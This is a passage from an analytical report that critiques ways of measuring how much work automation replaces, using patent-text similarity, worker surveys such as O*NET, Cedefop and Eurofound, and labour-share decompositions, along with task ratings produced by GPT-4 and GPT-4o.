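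The last step combines task scores into a score for each occupation. A core task, which O*NET classes as both relevant and important to the occupation, has a weight of 2/3 divided by the occupation's number of tasks. A supplemental task has half that weight. The weights don't add up to the same total in every occupation, so two occupations can get different scores even if all their tasks score the same. If every task scores 0.6, for example, an occupation with ten core tasks gets 0.4, while one with five core and five supplemental tasks gets 0.3.

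The weights also ignore how often people do each task, so they could greatly overstate how much of the working day is exposed. The American research institute RAND (2023) found that the tasks people do less often are the most exposed to technology patents.

### Which occupations come out on top

Of the 15 highest-scoring tasks, 12 involve loading, lifting or moving things. The other three show how matching words can produce errors. One is regulating "transmission loads" on power lines, which probably scores high because "load" also appears in descriptions of lifting equipment. Another is providing information about community health and social resources, which a labour-saving robot seems unlikely to do.

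Montobbio and colleagues repeated the exercise using the full texts of the labour-saving patents instead of the class definitions, and got a completely different list.

| Rank | Match with class definitions | Score | Match with full patent texts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Industrial truck and tractor operators | 1.00 | Robotics engineers | 1.00 |
| 2 | Machinery maintenance workers | 0.97 | Robotics technicians | 0.96 |
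| 3 | Machine feeders and offbearers | 0.94 | Solar panel installers | 0.49 |
| 4 | Hand packers and packagers | 0.91 | Radio-frequency identification specialists | 0.46 |
| 5 | Avionics technicians | 0.87 | Computer systems engineers and architects | 0.45 |

They read the second list as evidence of complementarity. On this view, the full texts point to the people who develop and install robots, and the class definitions to the people robots replace, so the contrast supports the original method.

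That reading is plausible for robotics engineers, but a simpler explanation is that robot patents and the engineers' task descriptions both use the word "robot" many times. Further down, the results look more like noise. The 20 tasks that best match the full texts include planning parties and asking which pesticides an animal may have been exposed to. Avionics technicians, who maintain aircraft electronics, are in the top 20 occupations on both lists, so the same reasoning would class them as both replaced and complemented. Machinery maintenance workers, who rank second on the supposedly labour-saving list, are in the same position as the mechanic in the invented example. The test does show that the choice of text largely determines the result.

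The occupations in the top tenth of the similarity distribution employ about 12.6 million people, or 8.6% of American workers. Montobbio and colleagues describe these jobs as at risk of substitution. They name material moving workers first among the most affected, followed by vehicle mechanics and other production workers.

The 8.6% follows largely from the choice of cut-off. If all occupations were the same size, the top tenth would employ 10% of workers whatever the patents contained, so 8.6% shows only that the highest-scoring occupations are slightly smaller than average. Montobbio and colleagues have some grounds for this cut-off, since scores rise slowly to about 0.4 at the eighth decile and pass 0.6 only around the ninth. That makes the top tenth a distinct group, but it doesn't show that robots could do those jobs.

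The results for broad groups of occupations are harder to interpret. Production comes first with a score of 1, followed by installation, maintenance and repair with 0.56. Healthcare practitioners score 0.50 and transportation and material moving only 0.43, even though a material moving occupation tops the detailed list. Montobbio and colleagues take the high rank of healthcare as a sign that labour-saving robots reach beyond routine work. They write that the table "pools" the scores of detailed occupations, but they don't specify how. If pooling means adding, groups such as production and healthcare would rank high simply because they contain many occupations.

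### Low pay and slow growth

Montobbio and colleagues also compared the scores with American data on wages and employment. The table shows their estimates, converted into the difference between an occupation scoring 1 and one scoring 0. The median estimates are less sensitive to extreme cases.

| Outcome | Average estimate | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wage in 2019 | 22% lower | 44% lower |
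| Wage growth, 1999–2019 | 15 percentage points lower | 11 points lower |
| Employment growth, 1999–2019 | 100 points lower | 96 points lower |
| Employment in 2019 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

On the median estimate, employment over the two decades grew by about 26% in an occupation with a score of 0.2 and fell by about 32% in one with a score of 0.8. The 2021 working paper *Labour-Saving Automation and Occupational Exposure* had also reported a negative relationship between an occupation's exposure and its number of workers, but in the published estimates that relationship is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

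The exposed, low-paid occupations were not fast-growing in general. Transportation and material moving, the group that includes warehouse work, was an exception and increased its share of employment. Montobbio and colleagues attribute this growth to demand. Amazon holds many labour-saving patents and is also the second-largest employer in the United States, with a huge workforce that moves goods. Robots can take over part of a warehouse worker's job while online shopping creates more warehouse jobs.

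They were surprised that these patents seem to target the lowest-paid workers, since in standard theory employers gain the most from replacing expensive ones. They connect this with what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technologies, which replace labour without raising productivity much.

Part of the pattern may come from the dictionary, which consists of the 2,309 words that appear in the definitions of technology classes. Many of these words name materials, equipment and physical operations, so manual work, much of it low-paid, shares more of them than legal work does. Legal occupations score zero. The link with employment is also weaker evidence of causation than it looks. The patents date from 2009 to 2018, and half of the employment change came before any of them. Factories may have been cutting these jobs for other reasons, such as imports. Montobbio and colleagues claim only that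 automation "might have played a role".

### Matching actions instead of single words

In an earlier paper, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020), the economist Michael Webb tried to preserve more of the meaning by extracting verb-noun pairs from patent titles and looking for the same pairs in O*NET tasks. A title such as "Method for sorting parcels" would match the task "sort parcels by destination". A pair counts for more if it is relatively more frequent in AI patent titles than in other patent titles. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, Webb drew 8,000 pairs from 16,400 AI patents.

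Webb applied the method separately to three technologies and found that low-wage occupations were the most exposed to robots, middle-wage occupations to software and high-wage occupations to AI. The robot result agrees with the findings of Montobbio and colleagues. They studied only robots, so their work does not show that automation in general threatens the lowest-paid workers.

Montobbio and colleagues argue that Webb's measure is flawed because patent titles reveal little about what a machine does and verb-noun pairs produce many false matches. But their own method ignores word order, so it can confuse electrical loads with boxes, an error that a search for "load" plus "box" would avoid. Their more serious objection is that Webb's method cannot separate technology that replaces workers from technology that helps them. For example, a patent for software that detects tumours matches a radiologist's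 task whether the software works alone or draws attention to part of a scan.

### Breakthrough patents

Most patents change very little, so Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) used only breakthrough patents in *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement*. They define these as the top 10% of patents on a measure that is higher when a patent's text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Amazon's 1997 application for one-click buying is an example. They matched the breakthroughs with descriptions of occupations in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, and covered technology from the mid-nineteenth century onwards. Breakthroughs from the 1880s and the 1920s and 1930s mainly resembled manual tasks, while those from the recent computer age were much closer to cognitive ones. Occupations with high exposure to these breakthroughs later lost employment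 and wages.

Studying only breakthrough patents can miss emerging technologies. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn of this for highly cited patents, because emerging technologies may not yet have gathered citations. Kogan and colleagues look for similar wording instead of citations, but they still have to wait for later patents before they can recognise a breakthrough.

Kogan and colleagues also came to doubt what their measure captured. They had found that the highest-paid workers had the largest falls in earnings, which fits poorly with the idea that machines simply take over routine work. In a later version, *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, they concluded that the measure seemed to combine labour-saving innovations with technologies that require skills existing workers lack. Similar wording in patents and job descriptions had identified jobs that technology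 was changing, but had not shown that it was replacing the people in them.

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, therefore built two measures. They had GPT-4 label every task as routine, non-routine or mixed, and it classed 62% as routine. They grouped the mixed tasks with the non-routine ones. They then compared each breakthrough patent with an occupation's routine and non-routine tasks separately, using word embeddings, which represent the meaning of words as numbers. An embedding would recognise that stowing cargo resembles loading boxes. In simplified form:

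Labour-saving exposure = share of routine tasks × breakthroughs related to those tasks

Complementary exposure = share of non-routine tasks × breakthroughs related to those tasks

If three quarters of an occupation's tasks are routine, and ten breakthroughs relate to each type of task, its scores are 7.5 and 2.5.

Their theoretical model explains why they treat the two types differently. When machines for routine tasks become cheaper, firms use them in place of workers, but cheaper machines for non-routine tasks make firms want more of the labour that goes with them. The model assumes this difference, and nothing in the patents establishes it. The instructions to GPT-4 define routine tasks as ones that can be "exhaustively specified with programmed instructions and performed by machines". The new measure is therefore partly an exposure rating, since a patent counts as labour-saving if it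 resembles a task that GPT-4 has labelled as one a machine could do. GPT-4's labels do agree with older work, with a correlation of 0.81 between an occupation's share of routine tasks and an established index of routine work.

The results give the distinction some support. Using US administrative records, Kogan and colleagues found that exposure to labour-saving technology reduced workers' earnings in blue-collar and white-collar jobs and across age groups. Exposure to complementary technology increased total pay in the affected groups, mainly because employers hired more people. New entrants earned more, but existing workers' earnings fell, especially among older, better-paid and white-collar staff. Technology that raises demand for an occupation can still hurt the people already in it if their skills are suited to older machines. A fall in pay therefore does not prove that a machine has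 replaced anyone's tasks.

### Job titles and job tasks

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) separates automation from augmentation without deciding which tasks are routine. It compares the full texts of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. Task descriptions from the 1939 and 1977 editions of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* represent the work people do (the occupation's inputs). Job titles from a Census Bureau index represent the goods and services the occupation provides (its outputs). A patent counts as automation if its text is close to the task descriptions and as augmentation if it is close to the job titles. A patent can also count as both or neither.

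For example, a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing matches the tasks of mail handlers, so it counts as automation. A 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails matches the title "Technician, fingernail", so it counts as augmentation. The matching procedure is the same in both cases, so any difference between the results must come from the texts.

The categories "automation" and "augmentation" don't quite match the usual meanings of the words. One of the automation patents is for a wash-and-wear coat, which the method links to laundry and dry-cleaning workers. The coat reduces demand for their work but doesn't do the work itself. Augmentation here means that an innovation makes an occupation's output better, more varied or more useful. A tool that helps a worker do an existing task faster could easily match the task descriptions and count as automation.

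Autor and colleagues use the measures to study where new kinds of work come from. They estimate that most workers are now in job specialties that have appeared since 1940. New job titles emerged in occupations with many augmentation patents, while automation patents did not predict them. Employment and total pay grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation.

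This is a demanding test because the two kinds of patent tend to affect the same occupations. If the method had only identified jobs with a lot of technology, both measures should have predicted the same change in employment. Autor and colleagues also tried to rule out that growing and shrinking occupations attract different kinds of invention. They used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patenting, and the effects on employment were still opposite.

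Of the four approaches, this one offers the best evidence that patents can be used to distinguish replacement from its opposite. But the scores cannot measure how much work machines have taken over, because a score twice as high does not mean twice as much automation. The results suggest that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980, but Autor and colleagues caution that their measures lack "sufficient cardinality" for a firm conclusion.

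### From a patent to a workplace

The same limit applies to the robot measure. Montobbio and colleagues rescale their scores so that the highest is always 1, and some occupation would therefore score 1 even if robots had taken over hardly any work. The score of 1.00 for industrial truck operators does not show how much of their driving machines do.

Firms also patent many things they never build. *Robots and the origin of their labour-saving impact* (Montobbio and colleagues, 2022) partly addresses this objection, finding that the holders of labour-saving patents are mainly companies that use robots rather than make them. Boeing held the most, with 45. Those held by Amazon and the delivery company UPS all concern automatic sorting and routing of packages or delivery by drone. A company that designs a sorting machine for its own depots has more reason to install it than a manufacturer has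 to expect a buyer, but the patent doesn't show whether the machine was ever used.

Montobbio and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot track who adopts the machines or how many workers each one replaces. They add that job losses could be much larger than their figures suggest if adoption is widespread. Losses could also be much smaller if the machines prove unreliable or cost more than the wages they save.

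Montobbio and colleagues defend the method as objective and general. It doesn't rely on experts, and because the comparison covers every class of technology, other researchers can apply it to other inventions by changing the weights. *Labour-saving technologies and employment levels* (Squicciarini and Staccioli, 2021) showed that the search for labour-saving wording also works on European patents. The method isn't fully objective, though, since people chose the three word lists and checked the flagged patents. Montobbio and colleagues also see the rarity of high scores as a sign that false matches are few, but the score for power-line loads suggests that a rare high score can still be wrong.

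The measure is designed to cover only robots, so it would not change if software took over an office clerk's data entry or a conventional machine took over packing. It also has no time dimension, so it cannot show whether the replaced part of a job has grown. To convert a high score into the share of work replaced, a researcher would need to know how many workplaces use the machines and how much of each task the machines do there.

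## Asking workers how automated their jobs are

Workers usually know when a machine has taken over part of their job. A clerk can report that software now enters the invoices, whether it is a new AI model or an old spreadsheet, and whether or not anyone patented it. Such answers describe technology that employers already use, which patents don't show. Because each worker answers separately, a survey can also pick up differences between people with the same job title.

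Workers can also report what technology has added to their jobs, so surveys can track lost and new tasks together. But O*NET and two European surveys each word their questions differently, and none of the answers converts directly into a share of the work.

### One question with five answers

O*NET asks American workers, "How automated is your current job?" They choose from five answers: not at all, slightly, moderately, highly or completely automated. O*NET scores the answers from 1 to 5 and publishes an average for each occupation.

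The automation question is in O*NET's questionnaire about working conditions. O*NET finds workers to survey through a sample of workplaces or through professional associations, and for some occupations it surveys experts on the work instead. According to O*NET's survey documents, each sampled worker fills in only one of three questionnaires, so most are not asked about automation.

O*NET aims for at least 15 completed questionnaires of each kind per occupation, but an average based on 15 answers is imprecise. If the answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error is about half a point either way, which is too large to reliably distinguish an occupation that averages 2.5 from one that averages 3.

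Comparisons over time are even harder, because each release of the database has new ratings for only some occupations and carries the others forward with their old dates. Suppose O*NET surveys only 600 of 900 occupations again between two releases. If the true rating rose by 0.3 in every occupation, the average in the data would rise by only 0.2, because the other 300 would appear unchanged. Researchers have to check the date of each rating and drop the ones carried forward.

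Workers can interpret the word "automated" differently, which is a bigger problem than sample size. A cashier might call the job highly automated because the till works out the price, or not automated at all because somebody still has to scan every item. On a car assembly line where robots do most of the welding, a worker who fits door seals by hand might rate the whole factory or only their own task. Workers also differ in what they compare their jobs with. Someone with 30 years' service remembers working with paper files, while a colleague who joined last year has only done the job with software.

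The average also hides differences between workers. An occupation scores 3 if everyone answers "moderately", but also if half the workers answer "not at all" and half "completely". A score of 5 doesn't mean that machines do all the work, because the workers who answered "completely" are still employed.

SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, combines the answers with official employment figures to measure the risk that automation will displace workers. But the question covers only how automated a job is now, and a highly automated job may be about to be automated further or may already be as automated as it can be.

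The question's great advantage is that O*NET asks it in the same words across hundreds of occupations, which makes the answers useful for checking expert predictions about automation. The answers don't distinguish AI from older machinery, though, and a review for O*NET recommends a set of new indices for AI's impact.

### A year of new technology in Europe

In the summer of 2021, Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, ran the second European Skills and Jobs Survey, which asked workers about a specific change. According to Cedefop's *Challenging digital myths*, the survey reached 46,213 workers in the 27 EU countries, Norway and Iceland through random phone calls and online panels.

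The survey in Cedefop's *Setting Europe on course for a human digital transition* (2022) asked workers whether they had learned to use any new software or computerised machinery for their main job in the past 12 months, or since starting the job if that was more recent. Minor updates did not count. Those who answered yes were asked whether, as a result, they no longer did some of their earlier tasks (39% said so), did some different or new tasks (54%), or did some tasks faster (59%). The first and third answers roughly correspond to replacement and augmentation.

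*Technological Change and the Upskilling of European Workers* (McGuinness, Redmond and colleagues, 2025) divides all the employees in the survey into five groups. Its percentages come from the raw sample, while Cedefop's published figures weight the answers so that each part of the workforce counts in proportion to its real size.

| Experience in 2020–21 | Raw sample | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| No new technology to learn | 58% | 65% |
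| New technology, same tasks | 14% | 12% |
| Gained tasks only | 10% | 9% |
| Lost tasks only | 5% | 4% |
| Lost some tasks and gained others | 13% | 10% |

In the raw sample, 18% of employees had lost some tasks. The weighted figure of 14% is the better estimate for the European workforce.

Cedefop mistakenly reports that 22% of workers both lost and gained tasks. In the weighted figures, only 14% lost any tasks and 4% lost tasks without gaining others, so 10% must have done both. The remaining 12% had new technology but no change in their tasks.

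Few workers lost tasks without gaining new ones, which McGuinness and colleagues argue casts serious doubt on earlier predictions of large-scale job destruction. But a measure of replacement should give equal weight to workers who lost tasks and gained others. If software takes over a clerk's data entry and the employer has the clerk handle customer complaints instead, the software has still replaced the data entry.

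The survey also covers only about a year. Cedefop contrasts the 14% who had lost tasks with the 35% who thought that new technology in their workplace could or would do part or all of their job, and attributes such fears largely to misinformation or lack of exposure to technology. That seems unfair to the workers, because if everyone had a 14% chance of losing some tasks each year, regardless of what had happened before, 36% would have lost some after three years. The pandemic could also have made 2020–21 a poor guide to other years, since it sped up the spread of digital tools. Cedefop interviewed people more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, so the results are of little use for judging the effects of current AI.

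### Which workers lost tasks

Among people who had learned new technology, 45% of those in manual occupations and 43% of those in elementary occupations, such as cleaning and labouring, had stopped doing some tasks. The share was 38% in skilled occupations and 36% in semi-skilled ones. By industry, it ranged from 31% in education to 50% in agriculture.

These percentages leave out everyone who had no new technology to learn, so they are not enough to conclude that technology took over more work at the bottom of the labour market. The raw counts that McGuinness and colleagues give for education show how much the omission matters.

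| Level of education | Had new technology | Lost tasks, among those with new technology | Lost tasks, among all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28.3% | 51.4% | 14.5% |
| Medium | 33.9% | 42.8% | 14.5% |
| High | 50.0% | 41.0% | 20.5% |

Among workers who got new technology, the least educated were the most likely to lose tasks. But they were also the least likely to get any, so across all workers, the highly educated lost tasks most often. An exposure index covers everyone in an occupation, so it is fairer to compare it with the figures for all workers, in the last column. The order of occupations may also reverse when all workers are counted, because 42% of computer users in skilled occupations had learned new software, compared with 24% in elementary ones.

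The survey is too small to break down by detailed occupation. The international classification has 436 detailed occupations, so the 46,213 workers average about 106 per occupation, and fewer than four per occupation in each country. A researcher can use the survey to compare manual with skilled work, but not bookkeepers with payroll clerks in Portugal.

McGuinness and colleagues also tested the common idea that technology takes over repetitive work, and found no sign that people who had lost tasks were more likely to have repetitive jobs. Of those who had only lost tasks, 22% described their work as repetitive, compared with 27% of those without new technology.

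This is weak evidence against the idea because the workers described their jobs after the change. If software had taken over the repetitive part of a job, the worker would report less repetition afterwards. But Cedefop found that workers whose tasks technology had taken over were especially likely to spend more time than before on short, repetitive tasks. To find out which kind of task had gone, the survey would have needed a question about what the job was like a year earlier.

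The survey's first wave, in 2014, used a different measure. Cedefop found that 43% of employees had seen new machines or computer systems introduced at their workplace. In a 2023 paper, McGuinness and two co-authors used the same wave to study "skills-displacing" technological change, meaning change that could make a worker's skills outdated. Such change affected 16% of workers, ranging from under 7% in Bulgaria to 28% in Estonia, and was more common in high-skilled occupations.

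The 16% and the later 14% don't form a trend, despite being similar, because having skills become obsolete is different from having tasks automated. A translator might expect software to make some skills obsolete while still doing every task, and a warehouse worker might hand over a task that took no particular skill.

### Tasks that technology removed or created

Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, asks a broader question in its European Working Conditions Survey. The question also covers people who had no new system to learn. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* (2025) describes 36,644 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries between February and November 2024, with people aged 16 to 74 who had done at least an hour of paid work in the previous week.

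Respondents rated how far technology "Has removed some of your tasks" and "Has created new tasks for you", answering to a large extent, to some extent, to a small extent or not at all. In the EU, 31% reported removed tasks to a large or some extent, and 43% reported new ones (Eurofound, 2025). Men reported removed tasks slightly more often than women (32% against 28%). Eurofound's later headline figures were 30% for removed tasks and 40% for new ones.

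These numbers don't show that the loss of tasks doubled after 2021. Eurofound's printed statements set no time limit, so a secretary could count typing that disappeared in the 1990s. They also cover any technology, while Cedefop asked only about new digital tools that the worker had learned to use. On the other hand, Eurofound's 31% leaves out people who lost tasks to a small extent, and some of them would have answered yes to Cedefop.

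The results support asking about all technology at once. Only 12% of EU workers said they used generative AI, while 31% said technology had removed some of their tasks, so at least 19% reported losing tasks but not using generative AI. An index of exposure to language models, or a count of robot patents, would miss much of the technology these workers had in mind.

Eurofound's survey counts the workers who noticed a change in their tasks, but not the number of tasks or the hours they took. Eurofound's conclusion that technology creates more tasks than it removes therefore doesn't follow from the answers. If 31 of 100 workers each lost ten hours of work a week and 43 each gained one hour, more people would report new tasks than removed ones, although technology had removed 310 hours and created 43. The answers also don't support the headline of Eurofound's press release, *New technologies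 reshaping work, not destroying jobs*, because the survey only included people who had a job.

A removed task may also have gone to another person. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) used the same interviews to study employees whose work a computer program allocates, monitors or schedules. These employees were more likely than others to report that technology had created or removed tasks, and the link was strongest for programs that allocate work. If such a program redirects refund requests from one employee to a colleague, the first employee could truthfully say that technology removed a task, even though a person still does it.

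Careful testing can reduce misunderstandings by exposing confusing wording, but it can't ensure that everyone takes "to some extent" to mean the same number of hours. GESIS's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* documents a trial in which researchers at a German social science institute had people answer draft questions and then asked about their answers.

### How much work, and whose

None of the three questions measures how much work a worker lost. A worker who no longer fills in a five-minute form and one who has handed over half the working week could both report stopping "some tasks". The survey is therefore consistent with technology having replaced 0.7% of all the work, if the 14% of European workers who lost tasks in 2020–21 lost 5% of their work on average, or 7%, if they lost half.

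Surveys of workers may miss the people most affected by automation. Cedefop acknowledges that its survey covers only employees who kept their jobs despite new technology or found work again after being displaced by it. The resulting error depends on how employers divide up the work.

Two hypothetical offices have 100 clerks each. In both, data entry takes 40% of working time and customer queries take the rest. In the first, every clerk does some of each. In the second, 40 clerks only enter data and 60 only answer queries. Software then takes over all the data entry, and both offices cut their staff to 60.

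If surveyed, all 60 remaining clerks in the first office would report that they had lost some tasks. None of the 60 in the second office would report a loss, because they never entered data. Yet the true share of work replaced is 0.40 in both offices. Surveys of current workers therefore tend to miss replacement where jobs are specialised and employers dismiss people, and to detect it where jobs are mixed and employers keep people on.

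Eurofound has begun to follow people over time. In November 2025 and February 2026, it returned to people from the original interviews with its online *European Working Conditions Survey 2024 follow-up surveys*, which covered employment and career paths as well as working conditions. Researchers could compare what people said about technology in 2024 with whether they still had the same job two years later. However, only people who had agreed to further contact could take part, and those who have since lost their jobs may be harder to reach. Eurofound is preparing the next full survey for 2030.

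### A question that would measure the replaced share

A survey could measure replacement directly if it asked about hours. It would need a fixed list of the tasks in each occupation, including tasks that people have since stopped doing. For each task, interviewers would ask how many hours a week the worker used to spend on it, how many hours a person would need for the same amount of work now, and why the hours had changed. The survey would have to distinguish work that technology now does alone from work that a person does faster with its help, work that has moved to a colleague or customer, and work that nobody does any more.

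The invented clerk from earlier in the report might answer like this, for a 40-hour week:

| Task | Hours before | Hours now for the same work | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 16 | 4 | Software does the rest alone |
| Queries | 14 | 10 | The clerk works faster with software |
| Exceptions | 10 | 10 | No change |

Software now does 12 of the clerk's original 40 hours of work on its own, which directly gives a replaced share of 0.30. The four hours saved on queries count as augmentation. The question must specify "the same amount of work" because the office may have taken on more customers. The clerk could then still be working 40 hours a week, and a plain comparison of working time would show no replacement.

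Existing surveys have some of the elements needed to measure how automated a job is. A questionnaire in GESIS's *Pretesting of special module on ICT at work, working conditions* includes an item on "the time spent on repetitive and routine tasks", but it groups all routine work together. The US survey by Bick and colleagues asks about AI use task by task, so workers can evidently answer at that level of detail, but they may use AI for a task without handing the task over to it.

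The main weakness of asking workers about the past is that they may not remember it accurately. Few people could say how many hours they spent on invoices five years ago, and anyone hired since then couldn't answer at all. It would be better to record hours now and survey the same people again every year or two. This would be expensive, because the survey would need enough people in each occupation and interviewers would have to go through a list of tasks with each of them.

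They would also have to keep interviewing people who leave. In the office with specialised clerks, only the 40 who lost their jobs could report from experience that software now does their data entry. Even people who lose their jobs because of technology may not always know that it was the cause. Cedefop points out that a firm may shrink because a competitor has better technology, in which case its former employees would probably be unaware that technology played a part.

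## Inferring replacement from labour's share of income and from equipment

The main reason to infer replacement from labour's share, the part of an industry's income that goes to workers, is that it can reveal replacement that workers never notice. Clerks who lose their jobs because a rival firm uses software may not blame technology, but their industry as a whole now pays out less of its income in wages. The method doesn't rely on opinions about what machines can do. It covers old machinery as well as new software, and it includes the work of people who have since lost their jobs.

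Inferring replacement from labour's share of income rests on Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument that automation always lowers that share. In an invented example, an industry pays 60 of every 100 in income to workers and 40 to the owners of machines and buildings. New machines take over a tenth of the workers' tasks, and the wage bill falls to 54. If the machines cost 4 and competition forces firms to pass the saving of 2 on to customers, the industry's income falls to 98 and labour's share falls from 60% to 55%.

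The fall in labour's share depends on the cost of the machines and on whether firms keep the saving as profit, as well as on the amount of work replaced. If the machines cost only 1, income falls to 95 and labour's share is 57%, so the same replacement causes a smaller fall when machines are cheaper. If the machines cost 4 but firms keep the saving as profit, labour's share drops to 54%.

### Separating tasks from other causes

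Total pay equals income multiplied by labour's share. Acemoglu and Restrepo's decomposition starts from this and splits the growth of total pay into four parts: growth in output per person, shifts between industries with high and low labour shares, changes in the cost of labour relative to machines, and changes in how people and machines divide the tasks. De Nardis and Parente (2021), in *Technology, Task and wage-bill changes in the EU countries*, add a part for markups, the margin that firms charge above their costs.

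Nobody can observe the division of tasks across a whole industry, so researchers calculate its effect as whatever the other causes leave unexplained:

Task effect = change in labour's share − markup effect − relative-price effect

For an industry that starts with no markup, the relative-price effect is:

(1 − labour's share) × (1 − σ) × (rise in wages relative to the cost of capital − rise in labour's productivity relative to capital's)

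Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between labour and capital. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use 2% more machinery per worker. If σ is below 1, firms switch too little to offset the higher wages, so labour's share of income rises.

Suppose labour's share falls from 60% to 57%, a fall of 5%, while wages rise by 20% relative to the cost of capital and labour's relative productivity rises by 10%. The table shows how much of the fall the method would attribute to tasks, with small percentages added together.

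| Assumption | Markup effect | Relative-price effect | Task effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.8, markups constant | 0 | +0.8% | −5.8% |
| σ = 1.2, markups constant | 0 | −0.8% | −4.2% |
| σ = 0.8, markups rise by 3% | −3.0% | +0.8% | −2.8% |

The choice of σ affects the estimate, but less than a modest rise in markups, which halves it. Acemoglu and Restrepo's original version assumes perfect competition, so it has no markup term. Any income that firms gained from greater market power would count as automation.

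The last step divides the task effect into displacement and new tasks. It assumes that over five years an industry either automates or creates new tasks for people, but not both. A negative five-year average of the task effect counts as displacement, and a positive one counts as new tasks. If machines take over tasks worth 6% of labour's share and new tasks add 4%, the method records displacement of 2% and no new tasks. This is a serious weakness for measuring the replaced share, which should not be offset by new tasks.

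### Results for four European countries

De Nardis and Parente applied the method to France, Germany, Italy and Spain from 1970 to 2017. In all four, displacement sped up from the 1990s and new tasks did not make up for it. The loss was smaller than in the United States, partly because the creation of new tasks slowed there but picked up somewhat in Europe, with France a partial exception. American displacement was mainly in manufacturing, while in Europe low-tech services also contributed a good deal. In Italian manufacturing, new tasks outweighed displacement.

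Markups had been rising in France and Spain since the 1980s and explained a considerable part of the fall in labour's share there. In Germany and Italy they tended to shrink, which supported labour's share. A calculation without markups would therefore have overstated displacement in France and Spain and understated it in Germany and Italy.

The assumed elasticity is less reliable. De Nardis and Parente set σ at 0.8 for every country, although the published estimates they list for Germany alone range from 0.18 to 1.22. They also assume that all other technical progress makes labour rather than capital more productive, and they expect this assumption to understate displacement.

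The task effect is a remainder, so attributing it to technology requires independent evidence. De Nardis and Parente looked for such evidence by comparing displacement across industries with other data from 1995 to 2015. Displacement was larger where investment in software had grown faster, which supports the technological explanation and fits the finding about services. They found no clear link with the number of industrial robots, but that may only mean that robot numbers are a poor measure of automation in shops and offices, as 99% of the robots installed in the EU are in manufacturing.

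Trade could also explain a fall in labour's share. A clothing firm that closes its sewing room and imports finished garments can reduce the share just as it would by using machines to sew. In these data, however, industries that imported more of their parts and materials had less displacement, and competition from Chinese imports made no clear difference. I would treat both results cautiously because the full comparison has only 41 observations.

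The method works less well for Spain, where displacement was considerably larger than technology, trade and union membership could explain. De Nardis and Parente attribute the difference to changes in the country's institutions. If they are right, part of what the method labels as displacement by technology had another cause.

A fall in labour's share is also weak evidence of job losses. De Nardis and Parente cite Koch and colleagues (2019), who found that Spanish firms with industrial robots had created jobs, at a net rate of 10% over four years, even though labour's share seemed to fall. The method can't cover the whole economy. De Nardis and Parente left out public administration, because national accounts record no profit for it, and real estate, because most of its income comes from buildings.

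### From industries to groups of workers

Labour's share describes an industry, but an industry employs many kinds of people. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2022 measure of task displacement divides the loss among groups of workers, which they define by characteristics such as age and education:

Task displacement = Σ (share of the group's wages earned in the industry × group's relative concentration in routine jobs there × fall in labour's share tied to automation)

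The sum runs over all industries. The last term includes only the part of the fall in labour's share that is associated with the adoption of robots, other machinery and software, which excludes some of the other causes. A relative concentration of 1 means the group's members are as likely as the industry's average worker to be in a routine job.

Two hypothetical groups of workers each earn half their wages in manufacturing, where automation has cut labour's share of income by 20%, and half in retail, where automation has cut it by 5%.

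| Group | Concentration in manufacturing | Concentration in retail | Task displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers without a degree | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 × 1.6 × 20% + 0.5 × 1.0 × 5% = 18.5% |
| Workers with a degree | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8 × 5% = 7.0% |

Both groups work in the same industries, so the same income data apply to both. The difference between 18.5% and 7.0% comes entirely from a judgement about which jobs are routine. Even if the machines in these factories had taken over the work of graduate planners, the measure would still assign most of the loss to people without degrees.

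This brings back the kind of task rating that the approach was supposed to avoid. The rating has a smaller role than in an exposure index, because the income data still determine how much each industry lost. But it determines which workers lost that income, and a comparison of occupations depends on this.

### A comparison with ratings by GPT-4o

Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, compared this measure with ratings that need no income data. Fan gave GPT-4o 19,200 O*NET tasks from 862 occupations and asked whether industrial robots, machines and computers without AI could do each task with no human intervention, and whether AI could. GPT-4o answered yes to the AI question for about 6,000 tasks, and to the question about older technology for a similar number. An occupation's score is its share of yes answers.

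| Occupation | Older automation | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textile sewing machine operators | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Licensed practical nurses | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Economists and market researchers | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Electrical engineers | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Chief executives and administrators | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Most of these look sensible, but it is hard to believe that machines without AI could do nearly half of a practical nurse's tasks, almost as large a share as for a sewing machine operator.

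Fan could not compare the scores with Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure occupation by occupation, because theirs covers groups of workers. Fan instead plots each measure against median wages in 1980 and finds the two patterns "strikingly similar". This is weaker support than it sounds, because the measures could still disagree about occupations with the same wage. If truck drivers and machine operators earned the same in 1980, for example, one measure could attribute all the automation at that wage to the drivers and the other could attribute it all to the operators, and the two charts would still look alike.

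Fan also reports a strong correlation between the GPT-4o scores and an older index of routine work, and a similar pattern for automation patents. These comparisons do use occupations, but the charts average over groups of them, which hides much of the disagreement about individual occupations. The routine-work index is itself a rating. GPT-4o had probably learned from decades of writing about which jobs machines had taken over, so some of the agreement could be hindsight.

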